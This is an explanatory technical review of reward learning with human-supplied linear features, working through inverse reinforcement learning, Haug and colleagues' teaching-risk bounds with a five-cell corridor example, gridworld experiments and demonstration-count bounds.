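# Supplying linear feature functions to reward learners: how far it prevents unintended behaviour

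## What does it mean to give a reward learner its features?

In reward learning, a machine-learning system infers from human input what it should pursue. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes a reward function, a rule that scores each situation, and the system searches for behaviour that collects a high total. Writing this rule can be harder than doing the task. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) gave the example of highway driving, where a driver trades off following distance, speed, pedestrians, the curb and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane. They could drive but were not confident that they could write down that trade-off. A reward learner uses input that people can supply more easily, such as demonstrations, corrections or choices between two attempts, to build a reward model. This function scores states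 or whole courses of behaviour, and the system then optimises it.

Many reward models fit the same human input, and some of them are wrong in ways that only show later. One remedy is for people to supply the features, the quantities the reward may depend on. The learner then only has to learn how much each one matters.

### A robot, a cup and a laptop

Suppose a robot arm is carrying a cup of coffee across a table, and a laptop is in the way. The state, written s, describes the scene at one moment. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021) used up to 36 numbers for it: 27 coordinates for the positions of the arm's joints and the objects, and nine numbers for the orientation of the hand. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and a trajectory is the sequence of states and actions the arm goes through when it follows a policy.

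A feature turns a state into a single number that measures one aspect of it. For this scene Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, define four: the horizontal distance from the hand to the laptop, the height of the hand above the table, the horizontal distance to the nearby person, and how closely the hand's vertical axis lines up with true vertical, which measures how upright the cup is. Write the list of feature values as φ(s). A linear reward is a weighted sum of them:

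R(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + w_kφ_k(s)

A positive weight on laptop distance rewards staying far from the laptop, and a zero weight makes the laptop irrelevant to the reward. Given the features, the learner has to find four weights.

The linear form has a convenient consequence. The value of a policy π is the total reward it collects on average, with each later step discounted by a factor γ just below 1. Since the weights are the same at every step, they come outside the sum:

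E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ)] = E[Σ γᵗ w·φ(sₜ)] = w·E[Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ)] = w·μ(π)

The vector μ(π) holds the policy's feature expectations, which are the discounted totals of each feature that the policy collects on average. Suppose the only features are uprightness and nearness to the laptop, with weights 1 and −2. A policy that carries the cup straight over the laptop might collect 8 units of uprightness and 3 of nearness, for a value of 2. One that goes around it might collect 8 and 0.5, for a value of 7. Nothing else about the two policies affects their value, so if the person also dislikes jerky movement, this reward cannot represent that preference.

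### Finding the weights

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from demonstrated behaviour. Abbeel and Ng's version works by feature matching. It estimates the demonstrator's feature expectations by averaging the discounted features along the demonstrated trajectories, then searches for a policy with similar feature expectations. If the two vectors are within a distance ε of each other, the two policies differ in value by at most ε for every reward weight vector of length 1 or less, including the true one, which the learner is not given.

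The algorithm begins with an arbitrary policy. It searches for weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest possible margin, computes the best policy for those weights, adds that policy to the list and repeats. It stops when the margin falls to ε, at which point some mixture of the listed policies performs about as well as the demonstrator. The final weights need not be the demonstrator's. The review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also notes that matching is enough for imitation but does not identify a unique set of weights. This matters when the robot moves to a different table, because it must plan again from its weights, and weights that led to the same behaviour on the old table can lead to different behaviour on the new one.

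Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, took up this ambiguity. If all the weights are zero, every policy is optimal, so any demonstration at all is consistent with a reward of nothing. And when a demonstration is imperfect, many different mixtures of behaviour reproduce its feature totals. Their answer was to choose, among all probability distributions over trajectories that match the demonstrated features, the one that adds no further preferences of its own, which is the distribution of maximum entropy. Where actions have predictable results, it gives a trajectory τ the probability

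P(τ | w) = exp(w·φ(τ)) / Z(w)

Here φ(τ) is the sum of the features along the trajectory, and Z(w) scales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Trajectories with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely. The learner looks for the weights that make the demonstrations most probable, and climbs towards them along a gradient with a simple form:

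gradient = average features in the demonstrations − features expected under the current weights

Suppose the cup is 40 centimetres from the laptop on average in the demonstrations, but the current weights predict 25. The difference is positive, so the learner increases the weight on laptop distance. It stops adjusting the weights when the expected feature values match the demonstrated ones.

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on GPS traces they collected from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, covering more than 100,000 miles. They described each route with 22 features, such as miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns. On trips kept out of training, the model's most likely route shared 78.8 per cent of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 72.4 per cent for a model that always predicted the fastest route.

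Choices can take the place of demonstrations. The person watches two trajectories, A and B, and picks one. The standard way to interpret the pick is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))]

For a linear reward, the predicted probability that the person chooses A depends only on w·(φ(A) − φ(B)), the weighted difference in features. The probability is 0.5 when this difference is 0, 0.73 when it is 1, and 0.88 when it is 2. The formula is the maximum-entropy one, applied to two candidates instead of every possible trajectory. If A and B have the same total for laptop distance, the person's answers carry no information about the weight on that feature, however many such pairs the person judges.

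### Leaving the features to the learner

These methods don't require a list of features. In deep reward learning, a neural network takes the raw state as input and outputs the reward directly. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) presented this as a way to overcome the limits of earlier work, which relied on weighted sums of hand-picked features. The maximum-entropy gradient has the same form as before, except that the network's gradient replaces the features. Preference learning can use a neural network just as easily. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) describe the usual method as fitting a function such as a neural network to people's comparisons through the Bradley-Terry formula, and then training a policy on the result. They caution that fitting a reward to comparisons and then using it for a different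 purpose, training a policy, can produce poor policies.

With this approach, nobody has to think of every relevant quantity beforehand, but the set of candidate rewards is far larger. The network that Bobu and colleagues used as their deep baseline in 2021 had two layers of 128 units reading 27 coordinates. That gives it roughly 20,000 adjustable numbers, compared with four in the linear reward above. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of what can go wrong. A person demonstrates keeping the cup away from the laptop, and from that one demonstration the robot could equally well infer that the person wants the cup upright or prefers curved paths.

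Corrections are no clearer. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) point out in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* that when a person drags the arm away from a laptop, the same movement also takes the arm away from the table edge, lengthens its path and changes its posture. A learner can attribute the correction to any of these effects and still fit it perfectly.

Linear rewards have therefore stayed in use in robotics. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) uses one but notes that the approach assumes the relevant features are known before deployment. An engineer may write the features for a linear reward, but now a network may also learn them, or a language model may propose them from a description of the task.

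### When the learned reward is wrong

Unintended behaviour here means behaviour that scores well on the learned reward but badly on what the person wanted. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a case on the same table. A person demonstrates the carrying task while concentrating on keeping the cup upright and avoiding collisions. They also care about the cup's distance from the laptop, but controlling everything at once is hard, so that distance varies between demonstrations. After learning from these demonstrations, the robot reliably keeps the cup upright but goes uncomfortably close to the laptop.

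The learner has assigned almost no weight to laptop distance. A path close to the keyboard therefore scores about as well as one far from it, and any small advantage on other features determines which one the planner chooses. The planner is working correctly, but the reward is faulty. If a motor had slipped and spilled the coffee, that would be a different kind of failure, which better features would not prevent. The robot's feature list already included laptop distance, so a complete list does not by itself guarantee the intended behaviour.

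### Two meanings of "linear"

In most of this literature, "linear" means that the reward is a weighted sum of features. The features themselves can be arbitrarily complicated. Even distance to the laptop is a nonlinear function of the hand's coordinates, since computing it takes squares and a square root. In their 2022 paper, Bobu and colleagues use a small neural network for each feature, trained on human input made for that purpose, and the reward is a weighted sum of the networks' outputs. They say their method would also work if a nonlinear function combined the features. In their view, the choice of features limits what a robot can learn, whatever function combines them.

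Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018) also use a linear reward in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*. Their teacher knows the true features φ(s), but the learner observes only a linear transformation of them, Aφ(s). They call the matrix A the learner's worldview. If the teacher judges the carrying task by all four of the features above and the learner observes only table height and uprightness, A has two rows, each picking out one of those two features.

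Teaching a feature means adding a row f to the matrix, after which the learner also observes f·φ(s). With the features in the order laptop, table, person, uprightness, the row (1, 0, 0, 0) supplies laptop distance, and the row (½, 0, ½, 0) supplies the average of the distances to the laptop and the person. Every teachable feature is a weighted sum of features the teacher already has, so no row could express "stay away from the laptop, but only when the cup is full" unless the teacher's own list contained a feature for that. A teacher free to choose any row could choose the true weights and convey the whole reward in one step, so Haug and colleagues restrict the teacher to a fixed, finite set of features. They suggest that in practice, teaching a feature might mean installing another sensor on a car or making a human pupil aware of something they had overlooked.

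"Linear feature function" can mean a feature used in a linear reward function, or a feature that is itself a linear function of the teacher's own features. Only the second meaning restricts which features a person may supply.

### The claim, and what would support it

In the related-work section of their 2022 paper, Bobu and colleagues write that deep IRL can lead to unintended behaviour once a robot strays far enough from the demonstrated situations. They then make the claim at issue, citing Haug and colleagues, that "providing linear feature functions as human input can reduce the risk of unintended behavior". In the next sentence, they propose having people teach features so that no engineer needs to write them.

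The 2021 conference version made a narrower statement in a footnote, which listed Haug and colleagues' work among earlier ways of coping with a missing feature and credited them with a method for "determining which linear feature to add". The 2022 section also cites them for nearly the reverse of the claim, that a feature set too poor to express what a person wants can lead a system to misread guidance and behave badly. The two citations are compatible. Haug and colleagues use a quantity they call teaching risk to bound how much performance a learner can lose through features it does not observe, and the bound tightens as a teacher supplies the missing features. But they compare learners with fuller and poorer views of the same features, not a learner that has features with a neural network that reads the raw state, which is the contrast the 2022 paragraph draws.

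A direct test would give the same learner the same demonstrations with and without the supplied features, let it optimise whatever reward it infers, and score the resulting behaviour on the true reward. Measuring only the accuracy of the learned reward gives weaker evidence, because an optimiser may seek out the few states where that reward is too high, while large errors in states it never visits don't affect behaviour. Bobu and colleagues measured both reward accuracy and behaviour in 2021. They compared learned and true rewards at 10,000 arm positions, and they planned paths between 100 random pairs of start and goal under the learned reward and scored those paths on the true one. Ziebart and colleagues' taxi result involved real drivers, but it concerns prediction and doesn't show how well a car would drive on the learned weights.

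Scoring behaviour this way requires a true reward. Experimenters usually stipulate one, and such tests don't measure whether the learner does what an actual person wants. Assessing risk requires looking at the spread of outcomes and at situations unlike those in training, not just the average, because a learner that usually does well but occasionally does something terrible is not safe. The comparison should also count the human effort of supplying features, since the same hours could have gone into more demonstrations for a rival method.

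Even if supplying linear features clearly succeeded, the success could be due to the linearity, the choice of features, or their human source. If linearity helps, a nonlinear reward built on the same features should do worse. If the choice of features helps, features picked at random should do worse. The human source helps only if people's features beat those that a program selects. Haug and colleagues compared chosen features with random ones, but in simulated gridworlds with a program as the teacher and no human participants.

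## What is the original evidence that teaching features reduces unintended behaviour?

Bobu and colleagues support the claim by citing a mathematical analysis with simulations that Haug and colleagues presented in 2018 at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. Earlier work on teaching inverse reinforcement learners had concentrated on choosing good demonstrations for a learner that already had the right features. Haug and colleagues asked what happens when the learner doesn't have them. In one of their motivating examples, a self-driving car learns from a human driver who may judge a situation by high-level features, while the car has only camera and distance-sensor readings.

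The model has finitely many states and true reward weights w of length 1. The learner observes Aφ(s) rather than the full feature vector φ(s), where A is its worldview matrix. Given enough demonstrations of the teacher's policy π_T, the learner can find a policy π_L whose feature expectations μ(π_L) match the teacher's in the features it observes, so that Aμ(π_L) ≈ Aμ(π_T). The analysis doesn't depend on which feature-matching algorithm the learner uses. The teacher knows the environment, the true weights and A. It can demonstrate any policy, even a suboptimal one, and can teach features by adding rows to A.

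### A corridor with five cells

Haug and colleagues illustrate the problem with a corridor of five cells, numbered from left to right. The agent starts in a random cell and must move one cell left or right at every step. At either end, it can only move inward. Each cell has its own feature, which is 1 when the agent is in that cell and 0 otherwise. The true reward weights are proportional to (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5, 1), so the reward increases towards the right. Under the optimal policy, the agent moves right until it reaches cell 5 and then alternates between cells 4 and 5.

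Now suppose the learner observes only the feature for the middle cell, so that A = (0 0 1 0 0). All it can measure about a policy is the discounted number of visits to cell 3. For the optimal policy this is 0.54 if the discount factor γ is 0.9, because the agent starts in cell 3 one time in five and otherwise only passes through on its way from cells 1 and 2. The mirror-image policy goes left and alternates between cells 1 and 2, and it also visits cell 3 0.54 times. A learner that matches its teacher perfectly could therefore adopt either one. With the weights scaled to length 1, the optimal policy scores 3.9 on the true reward and its mirror image scores −3.9, the lowest score any policy can get. (The corridor and the ordering of the policies are Haug and colleagues' own, and the totals follow from their definitions.)

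More demonstrations of the optimal policy don't help, since each one gives the learner the same measurement, 0.54. The teacher can do somewhat better by demonstrating a worse policy, which goes to the middle and then alternates between cells 3 and 4. This policy scores 1.3, and the learner measures 4.65 visits to cell 3. The only other deterministic policy with that many visits alternates between cells 3 and 2 and scores −1.3. Demonstrating the worse policy therefore raises the worst case from −3.9 to −1.3 but lowers the best case from 3.9 to 1.3.

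Demonstrations can't do much better than that here. Every policy in the corridor has a mirror image that visits the middle cell equally often and has the opposite score, so no demonstration can guarantee the learner a score above 0. The teacher can guarantee one only by changing what the learner observes.

### Teaching risk

Two policies are indistinguishable to the learner when the difference v between their feature expectations satisfies Av = 0. The set of all such differences is the kernel of A. Haug and colleagues define the teaching risk as the most true reward that one unit of undetectable difference can carry:

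ρ(A; w) = max w·v, over all v with Av = 0 and ‖v‖ ≤ 1

The risk equals the length of the part of w that lies in the kernel, so it is always between 0 and 1. A risk of 0 means that nothing hidden from the learner affects the reward, and a risk of 1 means that everything that affects the reward is hidden.

When each row of A picks out one of the teacher's features, the risk is the square root of the sum of the squared weights on features the learner does not observe, divided by the sum of all the squared weights. In the corridor, the squared weights are 1, 0.25, 0, 0.25 and 1, which add up to 2.5. The middle cell has weight 0, so if the learner observes only that cell, all 2.5 is hidden and the risk is 1. Teaching it cell 5 leaves 1.5 hidden, and the risk falls to √(1.5/2.5), or about 0.77. Teaching it cell 1 as well leaves 0.5 hidden, for a risk of about 0.45.

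| What the learner observes | Teaching risk |
|---|---|
| Cell 3 | 1 |
| Cells 3 and 4 | 0.95 |
| Cells 3 and 5 | 0.77 |
| Cells 1, 3 and 5 | 0.45 |
| Cell 3 and the combined feature (−1, 0, 0, 0, 1) | 0.45 |
| Cell 3 and the feature w | 0 |

Teaching the worst cell (cell 1) first lowers the risk by the same amount as teaching the best cell (cell 5) first, because squaring removes the sign. The learner needs to know about a large penalty as much as about a large reward.

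The last two rows of the table show how much the result depends on which features the teacher may use. The combined feature is 1 in cell 5, −1 in cell 1 and 0 elsewhere. Teaching this one feature achieves as much as teaching the two cells separately, because it already encodes part of the answer, that the two ends of the corridor have opposite values. Teaching w itself brings the risk to 0, but that amounts to stating the reward. The closer a permitted feature is to w, the less the learner has to infer, and the less a good result shows about teaching features as opposed to telling the learner what to pursue.

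The risk also falls slowly. To bring it down to 0.1, the observed features must account for 99 per cent of the squared weights.

### From hidden features to lost reward

If the learner matches the teacher's feature expectations exactly in its own view, it follows from the definition that the two policies differ in true reward by at most ρ times the distance between their feature expectations. In the corridor with only cell 3 observed, ρ is 1 and the feature expectations of the optimal policy and its mirror image are 8.3 apart, so the learner can lose at most 8.3. The actual loss is 7.8.

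Theorem 1 extends this to a learner that matches only approximately. If the mismatch in the learner's own view, ‖A(μ(π_T) − μ(π_L))‖, is less than ε, then

|w·μ(π_T) − w·μ(π_L)| < ε/σ(A) + ρ(A; w)·D

D is the diameter of the set of achievable feature expectations, which is the greatest distance between the feature expectations of any two policies. σ(A) is the smallest factor by which A scales any vector orthogonal to its kernel. If σ(A) is small, some real differences between policies barely change what the learner observes.

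The proof splits the difference between the two policies' feature expectations into a part inside the kernel of A and a part orthogonal to it. The learner can detect only the orthogonal part. Applying A multiplies that part's length by at least σ(A), and the result is shorter than ε, so the part itself must be shorter than ε/σ(A). Since w has length 1, this part accounts for at most ε/σ(A) of true reward. The part inside the kernel can be as long as D, and each unit of its length carries at most ρ of true reward, so it accounts for at most ρD. Adding the two amounts gives the bound.

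If the teacher demonstrates an optimal policy and both terms are small, the learner is guaranteed to behave almost optimally under the true reward, even if it adopts the worst policy that fits the demonstrations. This guarantee about the learner's final behaviour is the paper's central result on unintended behaviour.

In the corridor, the worst-case bound is far above the loss that actually occurs. Once the teacher has taught cell 5, the teaching risk is 0.77 and D is at least 8.3, so the second term of the bound is at least 6.4. The best and worst policies in the corridor differ by only 7.8, so the theorem rules out very little. But every policy other than the optimal one reaches cell 5 later or returns to it less often, so a learner that exactly matches the optimal policy's visits to cell 5 must behave optimally. Teaching this one feature therefore removes the entire danger, while lowering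 the teaching risk by less than a quarter. Even teaching cell 4 instead would have been enough, although it lowers the risk only to 0.95. The risk stays high because its definition counts every direction hidden by A, even if no two policies in the environment differ in that direction.

Haug and colleagues also interpret the risk as an obstacle to recognising good behaviour. According to their Proposition 1, if the risk is above 0, a truly optimal policy is suboptimal under every reward the learner can express. For example, suppose the learner observes only cell 3. If it gives that cell a positive weight, the agent should stay near the middle, and if it gives the cell a negative weight, the agent should avoid the middle even when it starts in cell 1 or 2, but the truly optimal policy does neither.

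Theorem 2 limits this obstacle by showing that, under some reward in the learner's features, the truly optimal policy scores at most D·‖A‖·ρ/√(1 − ρ²) below the best possible score, where ‖A‖ is the most that A stretches any unit vector. This shortfall approaches 0 as the risk does. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the learner will find such a reward.

Proposition 1 needs the set of achievable feature expectations to have a smooth boundary, an assumption the paper's own examples do not meet. In an environment with finitely many states, that set is a polytope, with flat faces and corners. At a corner, one policy is optimal for many different weight vectors. In the corridor with cells 3 and 5 observed, the risk is 0.77, so Proposition 1 implies that no reward in the learner's features makes the truly optimal policy optimal. But a reward of 1 in cell 5 and 0 everywhere else does make it optimal.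 So in small discrete environments, a learner with missing features can do better than the proposition implies. The proofs of Theorems 1 and 2 do not use the smoothness assumption.

### A new feature can weaken the guarantee

Adding a row to A can't enlarge its kernel, so teaching a feature never raises the teaching risk. It can still worsen the bound in Theorem 1 through the other term, which depends on σ(A). Haug and colleagues note that σ(A) is independent of the risk, since multiplying A by a constant changes σ(A) but not the risk. They don't discuss new features that closely resemble one the learner already has, but it follows from their definitions that teaching such a feature can worsen the bound in this way.

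Suppose the learner observes cells 3 and 5, and the teacher adds a feature that is almost the same as cell 5 but includes a trace of cell 1. The new feature is a unit vector at an angle θ to the feature for cell 5. For any θ above 0, the learner can in principle work out its visits to cell 1 by subtracting one reading from the other. The kernel is therefore the same as if the teacher had taught cell 1 directly, and the risk falls from 0.77 to 0.45. But σ(A) is √(1 − cos θ) for angles up to 90 degrees, so it falls from 1 at a right angle to 0.12 at 10 degrees and 0.012 at 1 degree.

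At 1 degree, ε/σ(A) is therefore 81 times as large as before. If the learner matches its teacher to within 0.1, that term grows from 0.1 to 8.1. The feature expectations in the corridor are never negative and add up to 10 when γ is 0.9, so D can't exceed 14.1, and the fall in risk lowers the second term by at most 4.6. The total guarantee is therefore weaker, even though the teacher supplied a relevant feature and the teaching risk fell by more than 40 per cent.

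This happens because the learner has to work out cell 1 from a tiny difference between two nearly identical numbers, and any error in matching them overwhelms that difference. If the matching were perfect, ε would be 0 and the problem would disappear. But the learner can't count on a perfect match, because a limited number of demonstrations gives it only estimates of the teacher's feature expectations. A person who teaches "distance to the laptop" and then "distance to the keyboard" could create this situation without noticing.

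### Choosing which feature to teach

Haug and colleagues turn the teaching risk into a procedure called TRGREEDY. The teacher has a fixed list of teachable features and a budget for how many it may teach. In each round it does the following:

1. It compares the learner's true performance with its own and stops if the gap is below a threshold.
2. It computes the teaching risk that would result from adding each feature on the list, and teaches the one that gives the lowest.
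3. The learner, now with one more row in A, trains a new policy to match the teacher's feature expectations in its enlarged view.

The second step uses only the true weights and the kernel of A, so the teacher doesn't need to know how the learner learns. It ignores σ(A), so it does nothing to avoid near-duplicates.

They tested it in gridworlds, where an agent moves up, down, left or right on a square grid. They divided each grid into blocks of 2 by 2 cells and gave each block its own feature, as with the cells of the corridor. The learner used a version of Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. They scored performance on a scale from 0 for the worst possible policy on the true reward to 1 for the best.

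The first experiment tested whether teaching risk is related to the learner's performance. The grids had 20 by 20 cells and 100 features. Haug and colleagues generated five random worldviews for each number of rows from 1 to 100, drew new reward weights each time, and let the learner imitate an optimal policy. They repeated this for discount factors of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, and in all three cases the spread of the learner's performance narrowed as the risk fell. This is the most relevant result for safety, because it means bad outcomes became rarer and milder. At high risk many learners still did well but others did not, and the learner's own view would not have been enough to tell them apart.

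The same experiment showed that the bound is loose, since performance was often high and varied little even when the risk was fairly large. Haug and colleagues call the bound overly conservative. A rough calculation suggests why. When the agent discounts the future very little, the best policy stays in the block with the highest weight and the worst stays in the block with the lowest. If the weights are drawn evenly from all directions, those two weights are typically about 0.25 and −0.25, so the policies differ by about 0.5 in reward per step, while their feature expectations are about 1.4 apart per step. The second term of Theorem 1 is then larger than the whole range of possible performance unless the risk is below about 0.35. A random worldview needs about 88 of the 100 possible rows to bring the risk that low.

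When future rewards were discounted less, learners did well even at high risk. Haug and colleagues explain that a patient agent only needs to know where one good state is, even if it is far away, while an impatient agent has to recognise the good states nearby. This suggests that missing features do more harm in tasks where the agent has little time to reach a good state.

A second experiment tested which features TRGREEDY picks. The grid had 25 blocks: two with high rewards, two obstacles with large penalties, and the rest with rewards near 0. The learner started each of 100 runs with a random worldview of five rows. In most runs, the first feature taught was one of the four blocks with large rewards or penalties. This is reassuring but unsurprising, since TRGREEDY has the true weights and looks for the largest hidden ones.

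The third experiment compared TRGREEDY with two other ways of choosing which feature to teach. One picked teachable features at random. The other, PERFGREEDY, simulated the learner's training with each remaining feature and taught the one that gave the best performance in the next round. Haug and colleagues averaged the results over 100 runs with γ at 0.9, each with a new grid of 100 features and a new random set of 70 teachable ones. TRGREEDY did significantly better than random choice in all their experiments. PERFGREEDY did slightly better still, but it took far longer to run and requires the teacher to know the learner's algorithm. If the teacher simulates the wrong algorithm, the prediction can be badly wrong, because two policies that look the same to the learner may have very different true rewards.

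The teacher had only 70 of the 100 features available, so it could not have brought the risk close to 0. Teaching all 70 to a learner that started with none would leave about 30 per cent of the squared weight hidden on average, for a risk of about 0.55. The learners therefore improved at levels of risk where the theorem gives only a weak guarantee. The theorem motivates the method but does not explain the size of the gain from choosing features well, which is an experimental finding about these grids.

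### A teacher that already knows the reward

The program that acted as the teacher had the true weights, w, which nobody has in practice. A NeurIPS reviewer of Haug and colleagues' paper asked how anyone could compute the teaching risk without knowing w. The published paper includes a procedure for computing the risk, but it still requires w as an input.

The objection is weaker in the simplest case, where each teachable feature is one of the teacher's own. TRGREEDY then always picks the unobserved feature with the largest weight, positive or negative. A person could make the same choice without numbers, by knowing which of the features the robot ignores matters most. They would also have to know which features the robot ignores. A program that reads the answer from a weight vector can't show whether people can judge this reliably.

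In *Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Kamalaruban and colleagues relaxed this last requirement for a different kind of teaching, in which the teacher chooses demonstrations and doesn't change the learner's features. According to *Interactively Teaching an Inverse Reinforcement Learner with Limited Feedback* (2023), they studied one teacher that knows everything about the learner and another that knows nothing about its features and can't observe its policy. But their condition for reaching the teaching goal is that some setting of the learner's parameters must already produce a policy nearly as good as the teacher's on the true reward. A learner that is missing an important feature may have no such setting, so this condition assumes away the problem that Haug and colleagues set out to study.

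A second reviewer saw the purely linear setting as the main limitation, and Haug and colleagues left nonlinear settings to future work. Their experiments can't show any benefit from linearity, because they tested only learners with linear rewards and had no deep reward learner for comparison. The results show only that, among linear learners with incomplete features, those that receive well-chosen features do better than those that receive random ones.

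A third reviewer found the experiments unconvincing and wanted the method tested in a real scenario, such as finding out whether a system needs another sensor. The reviewer also noted that the submitted version averaged over 30 runs without reporting how much they varied. The published version reports standard deviations over 100 runs, but all the experiments still use gridworlds.

The guarantee also covers only the environment where the teaching takes place. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) make this criticism of a group of teaching methods, including Haug and colleagues', in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*. They show that unlimited feedback in a single environment can leave the reward ambiguous, even for learners that have the correct features from the start.

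In the corridor, for example, a learner that observes all five cells has a teaching risk of 0. Even if it matches the optimal policy exactly, it may have learned a weight of 1 on cell 5 and 0 on every other cell, because these weights explain the behaviour as well as the true weights do. If a wall is then added between cells 3 and 4, an agent that starts on the left can no longer reach cell 5, so all its options are equally good under the learned weights. It may end up alternating between cells 1 and 2, whereas under the true weights it should alternate between cells 2 and 3.

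The 2018 theorems therefore don't cover failures far from the demonstrations, though Bobu and colleagues cite them when warning of such failures. Larian and colleagues address this by teaching in several environments. Their method first chooses environments that rule out different wrong rewards, then chooses feedback within each that takes little effort to give. In environments not used for teaching, its learners lost significantly less reward than learners whose teacher spread the same amount of feedback uniformly.

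Bobu and colleagues also describe the features as "human input", which the 2018 paper only partly supports. The human driver in its introduction is a teacher, but its outlook expresses the hope of representing an expert's knowledge as a reward function and teaching it to human learners. In that case the human is the pupil, and the teacher may well be a machine.

### When the learner can't or won't imitate

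A year later, the same three researchers, with Ahana Ghosh and Rati Devidze, studied a different source of mismatch. *Learner-aware Teaching* (Tschiatschek, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) considers a learner that observes all the features the reward depends on but has preferences or constraints of its own. For example, a car's autopilot might prefer motorways for safety when the demonstrations show the most fuel-efficient route. The teacher now adapts its demonstrations to what the learner is willing or able to do, rather than adding features. This is similar to the corridor example, where the teacher demonstrated a second-best policy.

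Their test environment is a grid of 10 by 10 cells with three kinds of objects to collect: stars worth 1, pluses worth 0.9 and dots worth 0.2. Coloured cells called distractors lie near the stars and pluses. The first of five simulated learners has no preferences, and each of the others avoids a larger set of distractors than the one before. One teacher ignores these preferences and demonstrates the optimal policy, which goes to the nearest star and stays there. The other knows the preferences and chooses its demonstrations accordingly. Tschiatschek and colleagues report the learners' average true reward over ten random grids:

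| Learner | Teacher ignores preferences | Teacher accounts for preferences |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no preferences) | 7.99 | 8.00 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 7.20 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 4.86 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 3.15 |
| 5 (most preferences) | 0.00 | 1.30 |

The second learner avoids the distractors around the stars. Demonstrations of an optimal policy show it only stars, which it won't approach, so it never learns that the pluses are worth nearly as much. It ends up with almost no reward, although it had every reward feature and an optimal teacher. In Theorem 1, the teaching risk for these learners is 0, but complete features protect a learner only if it can imitate the demonstrations. These learners can't, so ε is large and accounts for the whole loss.

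The size of the effect depends on how strongly the learner holds its preferences. Tschiatschek and colleagues varied two penalties, one for failing to match the teacher and one for violating a preference. When the mismatch penalty was ten times the preference penalty, all five learners scored more than 8 with either teacher, because they gave up their preferences to imitate the teacher.

The 2019 paper also drops the assumption that the teacher knows the learner's constraints. Its two adaptive teachers learn about them over several rounds by observing how the learner responds. The first keeps track of the feature expectations that the learner might still be able to achieve. Whenever the learner falls short of a demonstration, this teacher rules out a region around the demonstrated behaviour and demonstrates the best policy that remains. The second teacher starts from the learner's current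 behaviour and demonstrates better behaviour in the direction of the true weights.

With the second learner, now under strict constraints, a teacher with full knowledge achieved a reward of 7.62 on the 10 by 10 grids. A teacher that ignored the constraints achieved 3.94, and one that assumed every possible constraint achieved 1.68. The first adaptive teacher reached 7.50 after three rounds but fell to 6.85 by the end, which Tschiatschek and colleagues attribute to approximation errors. The second adaptive teacher reached 6.14 after three rounds and finished at 7.64. Both still relied on the true weights and could observe the learner's exact feature expectations after every round. As in 2018, the teachers and learners were all programs, and Tschiatschek and colleagues list tests between people and machines as future work.

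## Why should a short list of features leave less room for error?

Haug and colleagues' results don't explain why a short list of features should be safer than a network that reads the raw state. The three usual arguments are each only partly right: a learner with fewer unknowns needs less data, fewer wrong rewards fit the data it has, and people can check the result.

### How many demonstrations are enough?

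Abbeel and Ng proved a bound for their feature-matching algorithm. Suppose there are k features with values between 0 and 1, and the absolute values of the true weights add up to at most 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's total reward falls no more than ε short of the demonstrator's if the number of demonstrations m satisfies

m ≥ [2k / (ε(1 − γ))²] · ln(2k/δ)

The largest possible total reward is 1/(1 − γ), so ε(1 − γ) is the permitted loss as a fraction of that maximum. If the permitted loss is 10 per cent of the maximum and δ is 0.05, about 4,100 demonstrations are enough for the four features of the coffee task, and about 100,000 are enough for 64 features. Halving the permitted loss quadruples both numbers.

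The factor k comes from how the proof adds up errors. The learner estimates each feature expectation by averaging over demonstrations, and the error of that average shrinks with the square root of the number of demonstrations. If all k averages are off by the same amount, the whole vector is off by √k times that amount, so each average must be √k times as accurate. That takes k times as many demonstrations. The logarithm accounts for the chance that any one of the k averages is unusually far off.

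Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007), removed most of this cost. Since the absolute weights add up to at most 1, the error in a policy's value can't exceed the largest error in any single feature, so there is no need to control the whole vector. Their bound is 2/(ε′(1 − γ))² · ln(2k/δ), where ε′ is at most a third of ε. They believe the same analysis applies to Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. With the same permitted loss as before, the two formulas give:

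| Number of features | Abbeel and Ng's bound | Syed and Schapire's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4,100 | 9,100 |
| 64 | 100,000 | 14,000 |
| 16,384 | 44 million | 24,000 |

The last two rows correspond to a grid of 128 by 128 cells that Abbeel and Ng used in their experiments. They divided it into 64 blocks and gave each block a feature. A learner with a separate feature for every cell would have 16,384 features. By the second formula, it would need less than twice as many demonstrations as the learner with 64, which makes the length of the list look almost irrelevant.

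However, the weights can total at most 1. To give one block a reward of 1, a learner with block features needs one weight of 1, while a learner with cell features needs a weight of 1 on each of the block's 256 cells, for a total of 256. Scaling these weights down to a total of 1 makes the guarantee 256 times weaker, and restoring it multiplies the bound by 256², or about 65,500. So the number of features matters less than whether they can express the true reward with a small total weight.

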